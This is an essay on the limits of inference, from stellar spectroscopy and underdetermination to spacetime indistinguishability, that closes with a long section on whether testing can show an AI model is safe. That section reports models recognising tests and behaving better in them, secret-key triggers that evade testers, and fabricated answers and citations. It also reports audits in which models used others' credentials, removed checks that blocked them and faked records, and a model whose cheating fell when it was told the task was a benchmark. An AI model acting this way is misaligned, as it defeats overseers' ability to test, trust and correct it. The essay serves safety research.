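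Comte knew that such claims were risky. He pointed out that someone who knew no mathematics would deny that anyone could measure the distance to a planet, while someone who knew a little would accept this but deny that anyone could weigh the Sun. He therefore proposed a rule for questions about the stars. If a question comes down to visual observation, astronomers will eventually be able to answer it. If it clearly requires another kind of observation, they should give it up, and if neither is clear, they should wait.

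A star's chemical composition can be determined by visual observation. When a prism spreads sunlight into a band of colours, dark lines cross the band at particular places. Joseph Fraunhofer studied these lines in 1814 and 1823, and showed that light from Sirius and Betelgeuse has different patterns of lines. Hearnshaw (2010), in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*, concludes that Comte hadn't read this work.

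The dark lines in the Sun's spectrum became evidence about chemistry when Gustav Kirchhoff compared them with light from his laboratory. Sodium in a flame gives off bright yellow light at the same wavelengths as two of these lines, and in 1859 he concluded that the Sun contains sodium. He soon added iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the light of about 50 stars. They reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, but were wrong about four of them.

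So an astronomer with a prism could always have distinguished stars with different compositions. Comte was right that astronomers had only light to go on, but he underestimated what they could learn from it. Even the blind species he imagined could do astronomy if it built a detector that turned light into sound.

Astronomers did not work out how much of each element a star contains until the middle of the twentieth century. According to Hearnshaw, they first needed better instruments, more laboratory measurements and much new physics, including a theory of how atoms in a hot gas lose electrons. In 1925 Cecilia Payne used that theory to estimate the relative amounts of 18 elements from photographs taken at Harvard. She found far more hydrogen and helium than anything else, a result she doubted.

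Payne's work shows how much astronomers can learn from photographs with a better theory. But that theory depended on laboratory tests of its components, just as Kirchhoff's work had depended on experiments with a flame. A cleverer astronomer might have thought decades earlier of comparing sunlight with the light from burning sodium, but would still have had to burn sodium to make the comparison.

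### Ties that can end

Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes data equivalence from empirical equivalence. Theories are data equivalent if they fit the same data, and empirically equivalent if they share every observational consequence. In 1835, rival accounts of what a star contained were at most data equivalent.

In 1991 Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that a judgement of empirical equivalence may not last, because two theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives their reasons. New instruments change what people can observe. A theory also makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions, such as an account of how telescopes work, and scientists revise and add to those assumptions.

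Newton's laws predict the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in one direction. But many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible ether. If the ether was at rest, measurements of light could reveal how fast the Earth was moving through it. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this effect in 1887 and didn't find it. Their experiment made sense because, with the added assumption about light, a universe at rest and a moving one would produce different observations.

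Some philosophers defend underdetermination, the view that evidence leaves the choice between theories open. One of their standard replies is to compare whole systems of the world, each made up of a theory and every assumption needed to draw predictions from it. Adding an assumption about light then produces a new system and doesn't break the tie between the old ones. They can also accept that any particular tie may end, but argue that a theory still has a problem if it always has some rival. Moore's experimenter was in this position with the sealed machines.

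Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories with the same observable consequences can have different amounts of support. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, explains their example of continental drift. If every region of the Earth's surface has moved, each region's climate should have changed, and its old rocks should be magnetized in a different direction from its new ones. Measurements of the rocks support the theory of drift, so they also support the claim that climates have changed, even though that claim by itself predicts nothing about magnetism. A rival claim about climate with no connection to drift wouldn't get this support.

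The example works because a claim about climate covers only a small part of the world, so evidence about other parts can bear on it. If every observation, including those of rocks, had the same probability in two complete worlds, no further evidence could distinguish them. Acuña and Dieks (2013) similarly conclude in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice* that Laudan and Leplin's reasoning is essentially correct but doesn't refute the problem of underdetermination. That reasoning shows that a tie can end but doesn't guarantee that it will.

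Some rival theories in physics make predictions so similar that nobody can realistically expect to tell them apart. *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (2016) discusses theories that differ over whether a particle has no mass or a very small one. Physicists usually take particles of light to have no mass, but a mass far below anything they can measure would fit their results equally well. Better instruments can keep lowering the largest mass that fits, but never to exactly zero, just as no number of tosses can establish that a coin is exactly fair.

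### A universe and its twin

Future instruments may detect things nobody has yet thought of, but if general relativity is right, none will receive a signal that travels faster than light. This constraint is enough to prove a limit on every instrument.

In general relativity, an event is a place at an instant, such as one corner of a kitchen at noon today. A spacetime is a model of all the events in a universe. The past light cone of an event is the part of spacetime from which light, or anything slower, could have reached the event. Observers can have evidence only about what lies in their own past light cone.

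In 1977 the philosopher David Malament called one spacetime observationally indistinguishable from another if every event in the first has a counterpart in the second whose past light cone has the same structure. In *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, Manchak (2025) outlines his 2009 proof that almost every spacetime is observationally indistinguishable from a different one. The exceptions contain what he calls a "God point", an event whose past light cone is the whole of spacetime. These universes are strange because the future of a God point also lies in its past, which allows a kind of time travel.

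The proof starts with any spacetime A that has no God point, and builds its counterpart by cutting and pasting:

1. Choose an infinite list of events in A, $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and so on, so that every past light cone in A fits inside the past light cone of some event on the list.

2. Make infinitely many copies of A.

3. In the first copy, find a region outside the past light cone of $p_1$. There must be one, because $p_1$ isn't a God point. Cut a slit there and a matching slit in the second copy, then glue each edge of one slit to the opposite edge of the other. The slits now form a wormhole, so a traveller who enters the slit in one copy comes out in the other.

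4. Join the second copy to the third in the same way, using slits outside the past light cone of $p_2$. Continue along the chain so that the first, third and fifth copies, and every odd-numbered copy after them, each keep one of the listed cones intact. The even-numbered copies take the extra cuts.

The result is a single spacetime, B, with infinitely many wormholes. Every observer in A has a counterpart in B with exactly the same past, since none of the cuts touches that part of the chain. An observer in A therefore can't tell A from B with any instrument. The reverse may not hold, because an observer in B who has come through a wormhole may be able to tell that they aren't in A.

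Manchak concludes that the universe would remain unknowable even to someone with access to every possible observation at every event. This is right if the observations come as separate records, one for each past light cone. An outsider who could also see how all the cones in A overlapped could reconstruct A. Nobody inside A can do that, because no event in A receives all the records.

The theorem is about the overall structure of the universe, so it doesn't undermine what astronomers have learned about Aldebaran. The light they studied came from inside their past light cone, which is the same in both spacetimes.

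Manchak argues that even if B is artificial, it refutes the claim that all possible observations would determine the structure of a universe. Requiring the laws of physics found nearby to hold everywhere doesn't exclude B, because cutting and pasting spacetime doesn't change its local properties. To exclude B, someone would need a rule about the universe as a whole, such as a ban on wormholes, and no observation in A could show that the rule was true.

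Perhaps induction could justify such a rule. Cosmologists often assume that the part of the universe they can observe is typical of the rest, which would give them grounds for rejecting B if they had seen no wormholes. Manchak is suspicious of this inference because people can observe only a tiny fraction of the universe. He borrows the cosmologist George Ellis's comparison to an ant that looks out from a sand dune in the Sahara and concludes that the whole world is sand.

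Successful inductions usually rest on some knowledge of the subject. A chemist who has melted two samples of pure copper can expect a third to melt at the same temperature, because chemists know that pure samples of an element behave alike. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how the unseen parts of universes relate to the seen parts. The philosopher John Norton calls inductions about the rest of spacetime "opaque" because nobody can see what would justify them. A preference for simplicity would favour A over an endless chain of copies, but observers in A could never check whether that preference had led them to the truth.

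### Predictors inside the world they predict

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves limits that follow from the fact that anything that observes or predicts the universe is also part of it. They don't depend on the speed of light or any other law of physics.

He calls such a thing an inference device. Let $U$ be the set of possible histories of the universe. In a history $u$, $X(u)$ is the way someone has set up the device, including the question they have put to it, and $Y(u)$ is its answer, with 1 for yes and $-1$ for no. Let $\Gamma(u)$ be the quantity in question, such as tomorrow's temperature. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for each possible value $\gamma$, there is a set-up $x$ such that in every history with $X(u) = x$,

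$$Y(u) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \Gamma(u) = \gamma.$$

For example, there must be a way to ask the device whether tomorrow's temperature will be 20 degrees that always gets the right answer.

No device can infer every quantity, because none can infer its own answer. To do so, it would have to correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer isn't no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no. A better sensor or a faster processor doesn't help, because the improved device still can't correctly answer this question about itself.

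Two machines, Alice's and Bob's, also can't both infer each other's answers if every combination of their settings is possible. If they could, Alice's machine would have a setting that made its answer always match that of Bob's, and Bob's would have a setting that made its answer always the opposite of that of Alice's. If Alice and Bob chose those two settings, the answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

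Wolpert points out that his limits would hold even for agents that could compute things no computer can or send signals faster than light. He concludes that, in a limited sense, Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error. Laplace would be wrong in this sense even in a universe without chaos or quantum randomness.

His definition is demanding, however, because the device must answer yes or no, be right in every history with the relevant set-up, and handle even questions about its own answer. The proof doesn't rule out a device that predicts the weather perfectly, or one that stays silent when it can't answer correctly. It also doesn't rule out a second device that answers the question the first can't answer correctly. Bob can find out whether Alice's machine answered no by looking at its display, whereas no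 observer anywhere in spacetime A can find out that their spacetime isn't B.

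## Does the argument show that no one can know whether an AI system is safe?

A developer who tests an AI model before release sees its responses to a limited number of inputs, much as the reasoner saw the colours that six buttons gave. The model might behave differently on inputs that nobody has tried. Even if every input is only 1,000 words long, with each word drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{5000}$ possible inputs.

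Three preprints from early 2026 use the indistinguishability argument to derive limits on what such testing can establish. Each result depends on premises that a tester may be able to make false.

### Models that respond to signs of a test

In February, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that a model's good behaviour in a test shows only that it belongs to the class of models that behave well in that test. The proof makes three assumptions:

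1. The tester sees the model's behaviour in only a finite part of all the interactions it could have.

2. The models that the tester has to consider include some that can respond to signs of a test, such as the wording of an instruction.

3. At least two of these models behave identically throughout the test and differently somewhere outside it.

No rule for interpreting the test results can tell these two models apart, although one may be safe and the other unsafe.

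The argument depends mostly on the assumption that such a pair exists. The two models would give the same test results even if neither could detect the test, just as boxes A and B look the same after six greens. But the ability to detect tests affects whether more testing would help. An inspector can expose box B by pressing button 7. If a box's button 7 gave red only when no inspector was in the room, an inspector could press it a million times and see green every time.

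If every possible test contains a sign that models can detect, there is a pair of models that no tester can tell apart. If testers can remove the signs, any given set of tests will still miss some faulty models, but for each one, some further test could catch it.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that must avoid lava. In tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, but in use they are present only half the time. One agent is careful everywhere, and another takes a risky short cut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the risky one 0.008 per cent. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the risky one 48 per cent.

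The risky agent could pass the tests and then fail in use without intending to deceive, if it had merely learned to steer by the guardrails. But a tester who removed the guardrails from a few layouts would almost certainly have seen the risky agent fail.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama language model to give one harmless label when its instructions described a test and another when they described real use. The model always gave the right label on new questions, but usually failed to when he reworded the instructions.

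He offers this in reply to people who expect training to favour simple models with no such switch. It shows that ordinary training methods can produce a switch when someone tries to create one, but not how often one develops when nobody intends it, which is what a developer would want to know.

### Failures that are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava's preprint, also from February, considers tests that occasionally include the conditions where the problem occurs. In one of his examples, engineers test a self-driving car on very few snowy roads, but the buyer drives in snow on nearly every trip.

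Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test inputs that trigger a failure and $\delta$ the share of real inputs that do. Let $L$ be how much more harm the model does on those inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester tries $m$ random test inputs and then estimates the average harm in use. Using the two-point method, Srivastava proves that for either a safe model or a faulty one, the estimate will be wrong on average by at least

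$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose $L = 1$ and the failure affects one test input in 1,000 but half of all real inputs. After 100 tests the bound is about 0.11, and after 3,000 it is about 0.006. If the failure never occurs in tests, the bound stays at 0.125 however many tests the developer runs.

If a system fails on one in 1,000 random queries, a tester needs 1,000 queries on average to see the first failure. The tester needs about 3,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and about 4,600 for a 99 per cent chance. A developer can easily run that many automated tests.

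These figures are for random queries, but a tester who suspects that snow is a problem can go and find some snow. Srivastava also proves a bound for adaptive testers, who choose each query in the light of earlier responses:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

In the same example, this is about 0.0002 after 100 queries, or 500 times smaller than the bound for random testing. To defeat adaptive testers, Srivastava scatters the triggering inputs at random, so that testers can't use earlier responses to locate the others. But random scattering also makes these inputs as rare in use, on average, as in tests.

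Srivastava needs someone with a secret key to make a failure both common in use and hard for adaptive testers to find. The model contains a check that only certain inputs pass, and only the holder of the key can feasibly produce them. Like the lamp with the secret key, this depends on an unproved assumption. Srivastava acknowledges that the result also fails if the tester can run the model's check separately. The theorem therefore applies to sabotage by someone with a key, and gives no reason to think that adaptive testers would miss the car's trouble with snow.

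Adaptive testing finds failures in practice. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for bad behaviour in its models. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records. One such finding can establish that a model is unsafe, just as a single red shows that a box isn't of type A.

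### Answers that may or may not be made up

People also have to judge a model's answers while it is in use. In a March 2026 preprint, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand argue that a supervisor who sees only the text can't reliably tell a well-founded answer from a plausible fabrication, however large the model is.

The first example is a question about what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A model that has only the question to go on is in the same position as the reasoner with boxes A and B, so it can't be right more than half the time both when the study exists and when it doesn't.

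However, a model's local state includes the effects of its training. If Dr Yamamoto had published a study, the training text might have mentioned it, and the model would be different. The bound therefore applies only when the fact has not affected the model's training or anything the model can look up.

Mason and Anand next consider a model that can look up documents and a supervisor who rewards its answers. The supervisor lacks the resources to check some of the answers. The supervisor sees the same thing whether those answers are true or false, and so gives them the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no training method based on these rewards can teach the model to give such an answer when it is well founded and decline when it isn't.

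The proof shows that the model can't learn this difference from the unchecked answers. But the supervisor can check other answers, and the model might learn from those to answer only when its documents support the answer. It could then do the same on questions that the supervisor doesn't have the resources to check. Nothing guarantees this, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

Mason and Anand also prove that adding more judges in sequence doesn't help if each judge sees only what the previous one passed on. The same limit applied to the appeal court with a single transcript. Their result doesn't cover judges who get new evidence, for example by checking whether a cited paper exists.

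Their experiments test the premise that true and fabricated answers look the same. The researchers asked four models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, 200 questions. Half had known answers, and the rest were about things like nonexistent people and fictional diseases. The researchers measured how well various signals picked out fabrications using AUC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen fabrication as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound answer. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect signal.

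Answer length had an AUC of 0.63, because fabrications tended to be longer, and the best text features reached 0.70. If the two kinds of text had been exactly indistinguishable, every feature would have had an AUC of 0.5, apart from chance variation. An AUC of 0.70 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.22 between the two.

When the researchers asked models how confident they were, the AUC was between 0.28 and 0.36, because the models expressed more confidence in their fabrications. A supervisor who knew this could treat high confidence as a warning, which would raise the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72. Mason and Anand present this result as a reason to distrust text, but it is also evidence that text contains useful information.

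The best single signal came from inside the models. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. The entropy of these probabilities measures how evenly the model spreads them, and it had an AUC of 0.757. Mason and Anand then compared ways of choosing which 30 per cent of answers to check:

| How the supervisor chooses what to check | Accuracy after checking |
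|---|---|
| No checking | 75.8% |
| Length of the answer | 87.6% |
| Entropy | 90.2% |
| Entropy, with a separate check of citations | 91.8% |

Choosing which answers to check by length alone gave about four fifths of the improvement that choosing by entropy gave. The models invented citations fluently and with low entropy, so entropy made false citations look more reliable than true ones. Mason and Anand leave open whether someone could train a model to fabricate other answers with low entropy too.

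The proof is valid at any scale, but it doesn't show that its premise, an exact tie, holds at every scale. The measured models didn't meet that premise, and larger models might come closer to meeting it or fall further short.

### When the model can't tell it is in a test

The argument can also work in the tester's favour. If a model receives exactly the same inputs in a test and in real use, it gives each response with the same probability in both, however intelligent it is. Any harmful response is therefore as likely in the test as in real use.

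A developer can make a test exactly match real use for a single response by replaying a real conversation word for word and letting the model write the next reply. This is harder once the model can act, because the tester has to supply a result whenever it opens a file or searches the web, and any inconsistency may reveal the test. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that this can happen even in simulations based on real conversations. A model can also deliberately look for signs of a test, for example by checking whether the company it has been told it works for has a website.

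Santos-Grueiro gives a bound for imperfect matches. Let $R$ be whether the model is in a test or in real use, with each equally likely. Let $Z$ be everything the model receives and $A$ its action. The action depends on $R$ only through $Z$, so by the data processing inequality

$$I(A; R) \le I(Z; R).$$

From this he derives a limit on $V$, the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in tests and in use:

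$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)}.$$

Information here is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose the only clue is a sign that is right 55 per cent of the time. It carries about 0.005 nats, so $V$ is at most 0.10, and no kind of behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in use than in tests.

A difference of ten points is still large if the behaviour is dangerous, because a failure that never happened in tests could happen in one in ten real uses. To keep the difference below one in a million, testers would have to ensure that the sign is right no more than 50.00005 per cent of the time. Clues can also add up over a long task. If each of 100 independent messages differs between tests and use by a distance of only 0.01, the distance for the whole series could be as high as 0.63.

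Even a perfect match covers only the kinds of use that the tester has copied. A tester can give a model a false date, but can't safely give it real control of a country's payment system to find out what it would do. A simulated system would be safe, but it might contain signs that it wasn't real.

### How well models recognize tests

Models already recognize many tests. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked language models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into tests and real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports results for nine leading models, with a highest AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of a model acting as an agent. The best model still did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), so the transcripts contained clues it had missed.

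An AUC of 0.83 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.41 between the tests and the real conversations, and an AUC of 0.95 implies at least 0.68. At these distances, the reversed argument gives a tester very little assurance, because it is consistent with a model behaving well in every test and badly in at least 41 per cent of real conversations.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activity. In all six models, a probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7.

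Such a probe may be responding to something simple, such as a test's multiple-choice format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines this possibility in eight experiments on 37 open models, and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks should specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A difference in format is enough for the reversed argument, though, because a model can respond to the format without representing the situation as a test.

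A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions underestimates how often it recognizes tests. *EvalDetectBench* reports that models without a written reasoning stage mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that can recognize a test may still behave the same way as it does outside tests. To find out whether recognition matters, researchers have to change what the model recognizes and see whether its behaviour changes, as the reasoner did by turning one of the two dials.

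Apollo Research and OpenAI did something like this in September 2025, when they studied covert actions, in which a model secretly acts against its instructions. According to *Xeno-Interpretability*, models could take fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and removing that reasoning could make covert actions more frequent. Großmann mentions a similar result from 2026, when Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on descriptions of evaluation procedures and found that these models refused harmful requests more often in safety benchmarks.

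*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the blogger peralice, reports a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models. The experiment used a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Telling the model in one added sentence that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence reduced the rate of the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent.

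peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task. The added sentence might also have worked as a hint to behave well. But Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of peralice's other tempting tasks, and then exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. If the model recognized the traps, its low cheating rate on them says little about ordinary work.

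Anthropic looked for the same effect inside the model. Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. For the system card, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity during simulated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a particular choice it made.

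| Model | Audit transcripts with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour. The 43 per cent could include many transcripts in which the model would have behaved just as well in real use. It could also include some in which it would have done something much worse. Anthropic still rates the risk from misalignment as low, and thezvi tentatively agrees. The table alone can't show whether they are right.

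Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites, on whether six models respect warnings. The researchers compared a safety test with similar cases from real programming work. The models' reasoning described the situation as a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases, so the models sometimes misclassified real use as a test.

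All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their success seemed to depend on what they took the test to be about. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

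OpenAI also finds that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, so a new model may detect a simulation that its predecessor treated as real. A tester who relies on the reversed argument therefore has to keep improving the simulation, unless its inputs exactly match real ones.

### Looking inside the model

A developer can examine a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as well as its behaviour in tests. If two models run on the same software and respond differently to some input, their weights must differ. A developer who has the weights therefore has different evidence about each model, and the indistinguishability argument no longer applies. The developer still has to work out how billions of numbers will make the model behave. No method can do this in every case, and someone may have deliberately made it hard.

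A record of a model's internal activity during a test provides less evidence than the model's weights. Santos-Grueiro points out that such a record can distinguish two models only if their activity differs during the test. He recommends this kind of access but doesn't claim that today's tools are enough for a guarantee.

One difficulty is that a perfectly safe model might also represent the fact that it is in a test, so finding this representation doesn't show that the model would behave worse without it. Probes found some form of it in all six models in the experiment described earlier. Researchers would also need to find out what the model uses the representation for, perhaps by suppressing it and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

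Srivastava calculates how many samples a tester would need when using a probe that flags the inputs that trigger a failure. The probe's quality, $\gamma$, is the share of those inputs that it flags plus the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. A perfect probe has a quality of 1, and one that guesses has a quality of 0. To estimate the average harm in use to within $\varepsilon_R$, with at most a probability $\eta$ of missing that target, he finds it sufficient to have

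$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon_R^2} \ln\!\left(\frac{12}{\eta}\right)$$

samples from real use and the same number from tests. For an accuracy of 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, a perfect probe would need about 39,500 samples of each kind, and a probe with a quality of 0.5 would need about 158,000.

Unlike the bounds for testers who see only responses, this number doesn't depend on how rare the failure is in tests. But this tester needs samples from real use, which Srivastava's other testers don't have. If someone could also judge the harm in each sample, about 740 samples would give the same accuracy without access to the model's internals.

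The proof also has a gap. It counts every test sample as evidence of how harmful the failures are, but only samples that trigger a failure provide that evidence. If the failure rate in tests is one in 1,000, only about 40 of the 39,500 samples would provide it.

Even someone who knew everything about a model couldn't always tell whether it is safe, because its safety can depend on facts about the world outside it. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind. This seems harmless, but a dangerous pathogen that nobody has noticed might rely on nearly the same binding. The model's weights would be the same whether or not the pathogen existed.

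### Enough evidence to make a decision

A developer may only need to know how often a model will cause harm in normal use, not exactly which model training has produced. Reviewers can estimate that rate from random samples of real use. If they check 3,000 random interactions and find no failures, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This requires reviewers who can recognize a failure, and it gives no assurance if people later start using the model differently.

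The three preprints don't contradict this kind of evidence. Srivastava proves his bounds for the worst possible models and says they don't imply that typical models have such hidden failures. Santos-Grueiro says tests remain indispensable. Someone who trusts a model because of its good average results might even count as knowing that it is safe, without being able to prove it.

Großmann agrees that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but argues that rare failures add up. If a model fails once in a million interactions and people use it 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. That may be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for attacks on hospitals. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, reviewers would need about three million random interactions with no failures. By then the model would already be in use,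 so they might discover a disastrous failure only after it had caused harm.

A developer can instead limit the model's abilities. Santos-Grueiro's proof requires a safe model and an unsafe one that behave alike in the test, so if the design rules out the unsafe one, passing the test may be enough to show that the model is safe. He accepts that testers could in principle identify a model's behaviour if it could not represent its context, but a language model without that ability would be of little use.

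Limits on a model's actions have smaller drawbacks. A bank can know that a cash machine holding £1,000 can't pay out £2,000 without knowing how the machine's program would respond to every possible customer. Similarly, a developer can give an AI agent a short list of permitted actions and have separate software block everything else. The developer then has to check that software and make sure no combination of permitted actions is dangerous.

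*Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal, takes this idea further. It combines a precise definition of safety, a model of how actions affect the world, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Großmann accepts that this could provide real guarantees but notes that they depend on the safety definition and the world model. If the world model leaves out the pathogen, the verifier will approve the drug company's request.
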